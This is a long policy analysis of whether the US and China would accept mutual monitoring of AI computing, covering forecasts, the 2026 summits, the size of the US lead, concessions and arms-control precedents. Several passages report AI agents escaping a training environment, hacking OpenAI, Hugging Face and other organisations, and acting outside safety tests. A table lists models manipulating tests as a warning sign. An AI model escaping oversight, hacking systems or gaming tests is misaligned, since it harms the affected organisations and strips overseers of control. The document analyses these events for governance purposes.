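The format of a question can also change forecasters' answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys* (2025), a critical commentary, reports that the Institute once asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X", the estimate was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The effect would probably be smaller for a question about accepting monitoring, but a careful survey would use both formats and compare the answers.

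Two published forecasting exercises are good models for one on monitoring. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy studied data on past cases, discussed them and then estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would be the first to build a certain kind of advanced AI. The average was 34% for the whole group and 28% for the forecasters alone, so the policy experts' average must have been higher. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), nuclear and policy specialists advised Metaculus's professional forecasters. An exercise on monitoring would need people who know how the Chinese security bureaucracy works, ideally including some who live in China, although those living there might not feel free to give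 honest estimates.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Forecasting these used to take a team several weeks and cost thousands of dollars, but a first answer no longer has to be expensive. However, Alexander lists conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else did, among the remaining challenges. Guest's forecast and the question above are both conditional. If no government makes an offer, nobody will find out which forecasters, human or AI, were right.

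## Do AI incidents and crises make governments more willing?

Many people who want AI monitoring expect governments to refuse monitoring of their own chips or data centres until there is a visible AI disaster or near-disaster (often called a "warning shot"), and to accept it afterwards. The weaker version of this claim is that such an event would make acceptance more likely, and the stronger version is that it would be enough to bring acceptance about. Guest's forecast relies only on the weaker version, since his "risk awareness moment" makes drastic measures possible but not certain.

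The events of 2026 are a partial test, because American developers' AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems in July, between Trump and Xi's meetings in May and September.

### How a shock could help

A shock might convince leaders that the danger is real. *The Scramble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical president who has become extremely worried that AI far smarter than humanity could slip beyond anyone's control, and who asks whether the AI companies can slow down and whether China would too. But believing in a danger doesn't commit a leader to accepting inspectors. If an American company's AI agents escape through the company's carelessness, Washington can fix much of the problem by regulating the company. It has a reason to seek a deal with Beijing only if it decides that it can't be safe, or would lose too much by slowing down, while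 Chinese developers carry on.

Voters might also demand action. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, another post on the forum, describes one way a pause could happen. Public distrust of AI keeps growing, probably because of jobs, and politicians respond with rules that slow AI companies down. Fear of extinction might play only a small part.

This distrust exists in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. But the possible reasons it lists include electricity use, job losses, inequality and cyberattacks, and a government can respond to most of these with domestic laws. Objecting to a data centre's electricity use does not imply support for letting Chinese inspectors visit it.

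Finally, an accident might show each government that the other is afraid too. A frightened government could still refuse a deal if it thinks its rival is calm, because it will expect the rival to cheat. Visible alarm on both sides should remove some of that suspicion. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that holds talks with Brookings, describes encouraging signs of convergence among AI companies, whose leaders in both countries have begun to speak more openly about safety. Its examples are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese company DeepSeek. However, Liang's concern probably won't make the Pentagon trust the Chinese army more.

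### How a shock could speed up the race

An accident that shows AI is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful. If AI agents can break into several organisations without anyone telling them to, an intelligence agency will wonder what they could do if instructed.

President Trump's public response to the summer's incidents fits this pattern. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), by Dylan Welch, describes him as sending mixed messages on AI safety, rejecting calls to slow down, and posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The president in *The Scramble* also has both reactions, wanting a deal with China but worrying that Beijing would use it to catch up.

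Fear of a rival's AI could lead to violence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that if other states see American AI development as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. They suggest that Washington could demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Letting a rival see some of America's AI computing might be one way to do that. An incident or crisis that makes American AI look more threatening could therefore, in principle, give Washington a self-interested reason to accept some monitoring.

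The two effects can cancel out, as the worked example from the discussion of monitoring technology shows. In its hardest case, monitors had to catch 80% of violations to deter cheating, but the monitored country could safely allow only 75%, so no deal was possible. Suppose an accident raises the deal's value to the rival from 30 points to 34. The rival is then tempted to exploit what it learns only if monitors catch more than 85% of violations (34 ÷ 40), so a deal becomes possible. But if the accident also raises the apparent value of a successful secret training run from 160 points to 360, monitors have to catch 90%, because 360(1 − p) equals 40p when p is 0.9. That exceeds the 85% limit, so a deal is again impossible, although both governments are more worried than before the accident.

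The kind of incident should therefore matter a lot. When a developer loses control of its own AI, secret training looks less attractive, because whoever runs it may be the first victim. But if terrorists or a foreign army use AI successfully, they show that it can be a weapon that works for its owner. The July incidents were a bit of both, because the agents escaped from OpenAI and hacked it, but were also impressively good at hacking.

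### What happened in 2026

| Date | Event | Left open | Monitoring included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–19 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; China announces that the governments will hold talks on AI | When the talks would start | No |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic models break into other organisations' systems | – | Not an agreement |
| 20 September | The US proposes that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security | How the system would work | No |
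| 26 September | Both governments announce an incident channel and further AI talks | What counts as an incident | No |
| 19–20 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent says they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would put this into practice | No |

The agreement to hold the talks came before the July incidents. A Chinese spokesperson announced it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement included no time frame, and Washington had not issued a similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. CSIS inferred from Trump's remarks that the presidents had discussed very little on AI beyond shared safety standards.

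There was already some alarm in May about what new models could do. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* transcribes interviews in which Bessent pointed to a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's model Mythos and said the United States and China would discuss how to keep such models away from non-state actors. Trump wanted "some guardrails" but said it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. In early June the historian Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between them.

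In July, according to Welch, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) puts the swarm at 700 agents. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations the same month. Over the following weeks, Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were also found acting outside the intended scope of safety tests. Because the incidents involved both American and Chinese models, neither country could treat them as purely the other's problem.

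The clearest early effect of the incidents was inside the American AI industry. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) links them to calls from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to slow the most advanced work. Even there, the incidents weren't the only cause. The first reason Amodei gives for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer.

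Relations between the governments did not clearly improve. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed the alert system. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented it as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". But an alert contains only what the sender chooses to include, and the other country cannot check it. Greer said the discussions excluded American export controls on chips, which Beijing most wanted to reopen.

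The United States and China announced their agreement on 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes talks "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. It also describes a channel for incidents but doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

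Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". That seems to rule out an international inspectorate. Kratsios didn't address whether two countries might check each other, but his statement gives little sign that the administration is moving toward opening its data centres to inspection.

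In Shenzhen the two presidents moved on to military AI. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and AsiaOne also mentions unspecified "other safeguards". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how this would work. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, so leaders seem able to make such promises without incidents like the summer's, which involved rogue AI agents.

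The same week also provided evidence of a race between the United States and China. On the Monday before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent then said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. By November, a senior American official was citing the danger of AI as a reason to stay ahead.

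Trump, Xi and Putin also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks that week after a meeting in China, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). This suggests the three leaders could still agree on at least some dangerous technologies, but it gives no reason to think Russia has changed its position on AI monitoring.

### How analysts read it at the time

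Analysts disagreed about how much concern over AI risks was driving the diplomacy. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published on 14 September, reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the September summit's agenda. Nine days later, Welch called AI just one item on a crowded agenda. The summit's results fit Welch's description better. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists tariffs, coal, rare earths, fentanyl and military communications alongside the AI channel, and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

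Welch still thought the summit was worthwhile. He expected little progress because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models, but he wanted them to build channels they would need once the risks became harder to ignore. This is a slower version of the warning-shot argument, in which the summer's incidents lead governments to prepare and a later shock makes them more willing to cooperate.

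The experts Lim and Kok interviewed disagreed about whether trust has to come first. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, expected substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the alert system needed no strategic trust, because it starts from the fact that both countries are vulnerable. His view resembles the idea that shared fear can bring rivals together, but he applied it to contact points, ways of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures, none of which would let foreigners check anything.

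Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the alert system was easily achievable but questioned whether the United States and China would use it well. The two countries have struggled to communicate in past crises. In 1999, for example, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Harjani also expected the competition between the two countries to change little.

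Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in August that the United States and China could verify an AI slowdown without futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Their paper, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, linked the companies' new support for slowing down to "months of cybersecurity scares" and loss-of-control incidents, but its title implies that politicians weren't ready yet.

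Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the Center's newsletter, in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Commercial rivalry may explain why they didn't. But both companies are American and subject to the same laws, and anybody could already use the models. Giving comprehensive access to auditors who answer partly to Beijing, as the proposal would require, is a far bigger request.

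### Other explanations for the agreements

The schedule of meetings between the two presidents seems to explain the timing of the September hotline better than the escape of AI agents in July does. All three AI agreements came out of those meetings, in May, September and November, and the American proposal came four days before Xi arrived in Washington. If the incidents had set the timing, one might have expected an urgent proposal in August, and there doesn't seem to have been one.

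Presidents who meet that often need something to announce, and an incident channel doesn't require either side to give up chips, tariffs or secrets. The channel also fits a wider effort to calm relations that began well before July. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, describes six months of mutual de-escalation before the May summit. Washington had eased some chip controls, and Beijing had suspended controls on rare earths until November. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and agreed on a memorandum about military crisis communications.

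Some Americans also wanted the talks for a reason unrelated to fear of losing control. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Such insight is a good reason to talk to a rival, but the rival would be nervous about inspectors for the same reason.

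The incidents probably had more influence on what the two countries agreed than on when. In May, Bessent talked about best practices and non-state actors. By September, after a summer with many AI incidents, the American proposal was specifically about them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had already recommended exchanges on AI incidents in June, so the hacks may have helped an existing proposal.

Alarm and communication both increased between May and November, but there was still no monitoring. That counts against the bold version of the claim, at least for shocks of this size. It is weak evidence about the modest version, because neither government is known to have asked the other for access. Without such a request, a government that had become slightly more willing to accept inspectors would have behaved the same way as one whose position had not changed.

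### Would a bigger shock be different?

People who believe that warning shots make governments more willing can reply that the July incidents weren't big enough, since they were break-ins rather than a catastrophe. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from late September, still describes the first AI crisis as something to prepare for.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim impossible to disprove, because any accident that doesn't lead to monitoring can be called too small. To avoid this, somebody has to say beforehand what size of accident should produce what response. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that would do something like this, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. As a hypothetical example, the two governments could agree now that if an AI system copies itself outside its developer's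 network, the developer's country must let foreign engineers examine what happened. They would then have less room to argue afterwards about what the accident meant. But Washington and Beijing haven't yet published a definition of an incident, so they are a long way from agreeing on what one should trigger.

Written scenarios can't settle the question either. In October, josefely combined various verification methods into a short scenario. It can help explain how the methods might fit together, but because it begins after a warning shot, it can't show that such a shock would make governments willing to use them.

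*The Scramble* describes more specifically what would happen in a panic, using the Cuban missile crisis as a parallel. It predicts an interim deal first, followed by far more money and staff for verification. Elaborate hardware features and cryptographic proofs of training can therefore mostly wait, since, according to *The Scramble*, a frightened government wouldn't trust them "on day one anyway".

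If that is right, the first monitoring available after a disaster would be crude. It would probably involve people visiting data centres and asking for records, much like the auditors Choussat and Khoja want. These visits leak more information than a sealed device would, so governments would need a more frightening shock to accept them. This is a decent reason to do some of the work on sophisticated monitoring before a crisis.

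Existing advice to the two governments mostly assumes there will be time. The IFP report recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Brookings is more cautious, suggesting that the talks take up red lines and limits on releasing models only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace supports talks, but doesn't want either side to explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or to share specialist knowledge in fields like biology. These limits are sensible for officials who are mainly worried about each other. The warning-shot argument depends on whether officials would keep the limits after a disaster made them more worried about AI, and nothing in 2026 tested that.

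The incident channel could eventually provide a small test of whether governments would accept monitoring. Suppose China reports that a model has escaped and that its engineers have shut it down. Washington would want to verify this, and much of the evidence would be in the records of the data centre where the model ran. If Beijing let American engineers see those records, even for that one incident, it would have accepted a narrow form of monitoring. The same would apply to Washington if the model were American.

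## Does it matter who is ahead, and what is offered in return?

Even a government that is very worried about AI will consider how a deal would affect its position against its rival. Most recent measurements put the American lead over China at between four and nine months. Analysts disagree about whether a larger or a smaller lead would help secure a deal, and about whether Washington should use its chip export controls to pressure Beijing or offer to ease them in return for concessions.

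### The case for near-parity

Near-parity is a situation in which neither side has a large lead. The argument that it favours a deal goes like this:

1. The country in front won't accept a limit that gives away its lead.
2. The country behind won't accept a limit that keeps it in second place for good.
3. So a deal is easiest when neither country expects to win.

Nobody seems to have published a full study of this argument, but parts of it appear in many places. In an article defending its treaty, MIRI responds to the objection that countries won't give up a lead if others can keep racing and overtake them. MIRI's answer is to cut outsiders off from chips, but this doesn't address the concern that the United States and China have about each other, since both would be inside the coalition. The argument's second premise is McGuire's view of Beijing, and it fits the wariness of stronger partners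 that Zhao describes.

A limit doesn't have to freeze the ranking. Suppose the two governments set a ceiling at the level the United States has already reached. With an eight-month lead, China would draw level in about eight months at its present pace, which Beijing might like and Washington would hate. A freeze that held each country at its own current level would have the opposite effect. If the countries were already level, the ceiling and the freeze would be almost the same thing, and they would have less to fight over. This is probably the best reason to take the near-parity argument seriously. (Its usual precedent is the rough nuclear parity between the United States and the Soviet Union before their 1972 agreements.)

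But the argument depends on what each government expects, and two evenly matched countries could each expect to pull ahead. Something like this may be happening now, even though one country is ahead. President Trump's officials think the United States can win, while McGuire reports that China thinks it can catch up. At least one of them is probably wrong, but neither has much reason to settle as long as both expect to succeed.

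In a close race, uncertainty about who is ahead could also frighten governments. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American chip controls, warns that just the perception that the other side is ahead could lead to escalation, including attacks on data centres. A frightened government might want a deal more, or it might decide to strike before it was too late.

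### Why a close race needs stricter monitoring

The opposite argument is that a little cheating could decide a close race, so each side will demand more thorough monitoring. An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose both countries agree to stop advancing, and the one behind cheats with a hidden project. Because it has few chips, the project moves at a quarter of normal speed. It would take eight months to catch up if the leader is two months ahead, and six years if the leader is eighteen months ahead.

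If monitors have a chance *m* of finding the project each month, they miss it for *n* months in a row with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. For the leader to have a 90% chance of finding the project before it draws level, that probability must be no more than 0.1. This requires an *m* of about 25% if the project needs eight months to draw level, but only about 3% if it needs 72.

The leader might cheat too, and a larger lead would shorten the time it needed to do so. Suppose it wins outright once it is 24 months ahead, and each month of progress takes four months in secret. With a two-month lead, it would need another 22 months of progress, which would take 88 months in secret. An 18-month lead would reduce that to six months of progress, which would take 24 months in secret.

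| | Two-month lead | Eighteen-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden work the follower needs to draw level | 8 months | 72 months |
| Monthly chance of detection needed to stop it | 25% | 3% |
| Hidden work the leader needs to win outright | 88 months | 24 months |
| Monthly chance of detection needed to stop it | 3% | 9% |

The follower needs the strictest monitoring when the race is close, and the leader does when the gap is wide. Both governments would probably insist on the same rules for everyone, so the higher figure in each column would apply to both, and the close race would still need much stricter monitoring (25% against 9%). But this result depends on the assumptions. If a 20-month lead were enough to win, a leader that started 18 months ahead would need only eight months of hidden work, and the two cases would be equally hard to police.

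The example also assumes that catching up or moving slightly ahead is very valuable. That is plausible if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. If a two-month lead brings no lasting advantage, there is much less reason to cheat and less need to check for cheating.

The two arguments are compatible. A close race may make both governments more eager for a limit but less willing to accept the monitoring, because stricter checks usually reveal more secrets (the transparency-security trade-off). A deal may therefore not become easy once China catches up.

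### How big is the American lead?

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines many tests. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the centre's nine tests used problems that developers could not have seen in advance.

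Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as a shock to people who were reassured by estimates of a six-to-twelve-month US lead. The headline went further than the evidence, because front-end coding is a small part of what these models do. CAISI's preliminary comparison included Kimi K3, but it estimated the model's hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

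The autumn results were mixed. In October an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). But by early December it trailed the best closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

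In June, a group of 49 forecasters on Metaculus predicted a much smaller lead, with the United States about two months ahead on 1 January 2027. The estimate varied little across three ways of measuring the lead.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, models that anyone can download were 8–10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Most of the leading Chinese models are downloadable, so this gap is relevant to, though not the same as, the gap between China and the United States.

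Percentages are even less helpful, because when two models are both near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can reflect many months of work. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put the lead at around 3% in October.

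A lead of four to nine months seems a fair estimate for released models, although the models companies keep in-house could make it longer or shorter. In the worked example, a nine-month lead would require monitors to have about a 6% chance of finding a hidden Chinese project each month, while a four-month lead would require about 13%. Uncertainty about the lead alone therefore doubles the monthly chance of detection that a cautious American negotiator would ask for.

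*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that Washington should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation (training on the outputs of American models). If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so they might slow down too. The United States would then lose less of its lead by pausing than the current gap in months suggests. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese laboratories rely on copying, which nobody outside them knows very well.

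### Should Washington press harder first?

McGuire's plan would move the United States and China further from parity. He sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could close every loophole in the controls while holding narrow talks on safety. He calls this third option "maximum pressure" and considers it the only responsible choice.

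McGuire estimates that much tighter controls could widen America's lead over China from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a profound threat, and would accept limits on their own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. In his view, a follower will accept second place once it no longer expects to catch up and fears falling further behind, which contradicts the idea that it would refuse.

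That could be right about Beijing, but it creates a problem in Washington. The US government would have to accept limits on its own AI, and probably Chinese or international inspectors, just after putting years and a lot of political effort into gaining a two-year lead. McGuire's strongest argument that it might agree is that terrorists with a dangerous model would threaten both countries. But the United States could try to reduce that threat by demanding restrictions on Chinese models while keeping its own data centres closed to inspectors.

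The plan would also be slow. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, an eight-month American lead would take ten months to grow to eighteen months. If China kept moving at half the American pace, it would take twenty months. During that time, Beijing would have good reason to fear what the United States meant to do with its lead. The Cairo Review essay warns that China might act against Taiwan, the home of TSMC, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

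In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House doubts that export controls can hold China back for long. Smugglers get chips through third countries, better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have, and countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from building the best model. DeepSeek released a strong model at a low price despite the controls. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but expects developers to find a way around any single point of control.

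The two sides agree that the controls leak. McGuire regards the leaks as a policy choice that Washington could reverse, while Chatham House attributes them to high demand. New leaks keep appearing. In September, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) covered a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Ahmed's story is mild evidence for McGuire because it links pressure on Chinese laboratories to a growing gap, though nine months is still far short of eighteen.

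If Chatham House is right, the controls lose value as leverage every year, which would be a reason to trade them soon. Its argument also counts against compute monitoring, because better algorithms make a chip count less informative. Chatham House still wants limits on computing power, alongside restrictions on who can use powerful models and checks on cloud customers.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, take a similar view of the controls and argue for a deal. They accept that the controls have slowed China but think this only postpones the day when China has very powerful AI, because it has plenty of skilled engineers and will eventually get more computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power also improves performance much less than tenfold, so America gains less and less from its extra chips. They recommend competing and cooperating at the same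 time, with commitments that each country can verify, "likely by tracking the use of computing power".

Brundage and Werner also saw an opening in Trump's style of diplomacy, which they expected to depend more on shared interests than on shared values. Events have partly supported them, since Trump and Xi have reached several small agreements on AI since May 2026, though none include verification. Brundage and Werner give good reasons why Washington should want a deal before its lead shrinks. They argue less convincingly that either government would let the other track its computing, and they offer the Cold War's joint nuclear verification experiment as inspiration rather than as a plan.

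### What could China get in return?

If a limit helps one country more than the other, the country that gains more can make up the difference by offering something in return. Suppose Washington gains 30 points from a monitored limit and Beijing loses 20 (invented figures again). Beijing will refuse. If Washington adds something worth 25 points to Beijing, and gives up 25 points to provide it, both end up 5 points better off. If Beijing loses 40 points from the limit, no such offer will work, because Washington would have to give up more than it gained.

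Access to chips is the obvious thing for the United States to offer China in return for monitoring, since Beijing wants it and Washington controls much of it. Data centres need a steady supply of new chips, so the United States could deliver them in instalments and stop if monitors found cheating. But every chip makes China stronger in the field the deal is meant to limit, so a US government that counts each Chinese gain in AI as an American loss would be very reluctant to offer them.

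Washington has already given up some of this leverage without getting monitoring in return. Chatham House notes that the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips subject to a 25% tariff, with no monitoring of China's wider computing in exchange. It also isn't clear how much China would concede for access to the chips. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that licensed chips still weren't reaching China. If Chinese reluctance is part of the reason, as the H20 dispute suggests it could be, access to American chips is worth less to Beijing than Washington tends to assume.

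Trade concessions such as lower tariffs wouldn't change the balance in AI, and either side could withdraw them after a violation. China could offer to ease its controls on rare earths, which have hurt Western manufacturers. But an AI agreement that depends on lower tariffs could collapse in the next tariff dispute. For this reason, Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, opposes package deals and wants safety talks kept separate from economic competition. Her advice would protect a hotline or an exchange of information from trade disputes, but it would also rule out most of the concessions that might persuade Beijing to accept inspectors.

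Shared benefits could include access to safe American models, or a share in medical discoveries made with them. But access to American models isn't worth much to a country that is only four to nine months behind and will soon have its own equivalents. Access would be worth more after a period of McGuire's maximum pressure.

Brundage and Werner suggest a smaller concession, reassuring Beijing that the United States doesn't intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. This might matter more to Chinese leaders than chips, but a promise about intentions is very hard to verify.

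Nobody seems to have published detailed terms for exchanging chips for monitoring. The closest is the MIRI treaty, whose members could normally buy chips that outsiders couldn't. The American and Chinese governments haven't tried such an exchange either. It would have been easy to raise at their September talks on AI, which took place alongside trade negotiations. But the talks left out chip export controls, as McGuire had recommended, and American officials who can't discuss chips have little to offer in return for access to Chinese data centres. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials had wanted a separate working group with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate.

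### Could a pact work without trust?

The same article quotes Sam Altman describing a deal between Trump and Xi as "like a one-page document". One page is probably enough to state a limit, but not to explain how anyone would check compliance.

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, has a more developed proposal. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. She doubts that the two countries will agree on how fast AI should advance, or on privacy, censorship or military use, but says both want to avoid catastrophe. She therefore proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development must slow or pause when the signs appear. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. In her view, cheating only has to be detectable and carry consequences serious enough that complying makes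 sense.

The pact wouldn't need trust, but it would need monitoring, and most of her warning signs are hard to see from outside.

| Warning sign | What a rival would need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Unusual growth in computing use | Satellites for the largest sites; power meters or network devices for the rest |
| Sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Tests of the model, including before its release |
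| AI doing more of the research on AI | Internal company records or interviews with staff |
| More sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests | Detailed records of those tests |
| Methods that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing | Knowledge of how the company trains and runs its models |

Without the other government's help, a government can see only growth in computing use, and only at large sites. Checking the last three signs would require more access to a company's secrets than checking a simple cap on training runs. The brake is no easier to check, for the same reason that Anthropic's waiting period would be hard to verify from abroad.

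Wagman says that independent evaluators based inside AI companies, as Dario Amodei has proposed, could supply part of the system but don't solve the problem between rival countries. She says the pact would also need Chinese evaluators, jointly trusted devices, or some way of catching false reports.

Monitoring could still be more acceptable at the start if the two governments began with declarations and satellites and agreed to deeper checks only after a warning sign. But the request for access would then come just as one country's AI had become unusually powerful, when its government would most want to keep others out.

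Negotiators would also have to decide which countries must pause work when a warning sign appears. If only the country where it appears must pause, that will usually be the leader, and the follower can use the time to catch up. If both must pause, the follower remains behind.

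## How well do the assessments use the history of arms control?

In 1946 the United States first proposed inspections that would have covered Soviet nuclear sites, so there are 80 years of evidence on how rival states respond to such requests. Writers on AI draw on this evidence heavily, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. That history is good evidence that bitter rivals can let each other's inspectors into very sensitive places, but much weaker evidence of how likely they are to do so. Two of the most popular precedents involved no inspectors.

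### How long do successful negotiations take?

Guest makes the most careful numerical use of history. He estimates that the United States and China would need about four years to sign CHARTS, his proposed ban on dangerous training runs, once both countries were alarmed enough. He started from five reference classes and gave each a weight.

| Reference class | Weight | Average time | Weight × time |
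|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on long-range nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 years | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | 0.78 |
| Inspection agreements between the IAEA and richer countries without nuclear weapons | 20% | 9.4 years | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | 0.96 |
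| Total | 100% | | 4.54 |

Guest then lowered the 4.5-year figure to four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He also thought that language models might help negotiators find compromises, and that preparatory work could save a little time. Other factors point to a longer time. AI is somewhat harder to verify than most of what these agreements covered, international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War, and even frightened governments might wait to learn which precautions work.

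The average depends a lot on the IAEA row. Without it, the other four classes average 3.3 years (2.66 ÷ 0.8). The IAEA agreements are also the closest to compute monitoring, because their whole purpose was to set the terms of inspection. The governments had already promised to accept inspectors when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet they took more than nine years on average to bring the agreements into force. Some were probably in no rush because they had little nuclear material to inspect. But anyone who expects inspections to be the hard part of an AI treaty should probably give this class more than 20% of the weight. At 50%, with the other weights shrunk in proportion, the average rises to 6.4 years.

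### The agreements that never happened

All five classes contain only agreements that governments reached, so they can show how long agreements take to reach but not how often proposals succeed. Suppose governments proposed 20 agreements and reached five, after four years on average. If they had proposed 200 and reached the same five, the average would still be four years, but the success rate would be 2.5% instead of 25%.

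Guest didn't make this mistake, because he based his 40% chance of serious negotiations on his own judgement rather than on these classes. But a reader who sees "40%" and "four years" in the same summary could easily assume that history supports both.

Leaving out failures also makes negotiations look shorter than they are. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts began working on ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, and that the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. Those ten years produced no agreement, so an average like Guest's doesn't include them.

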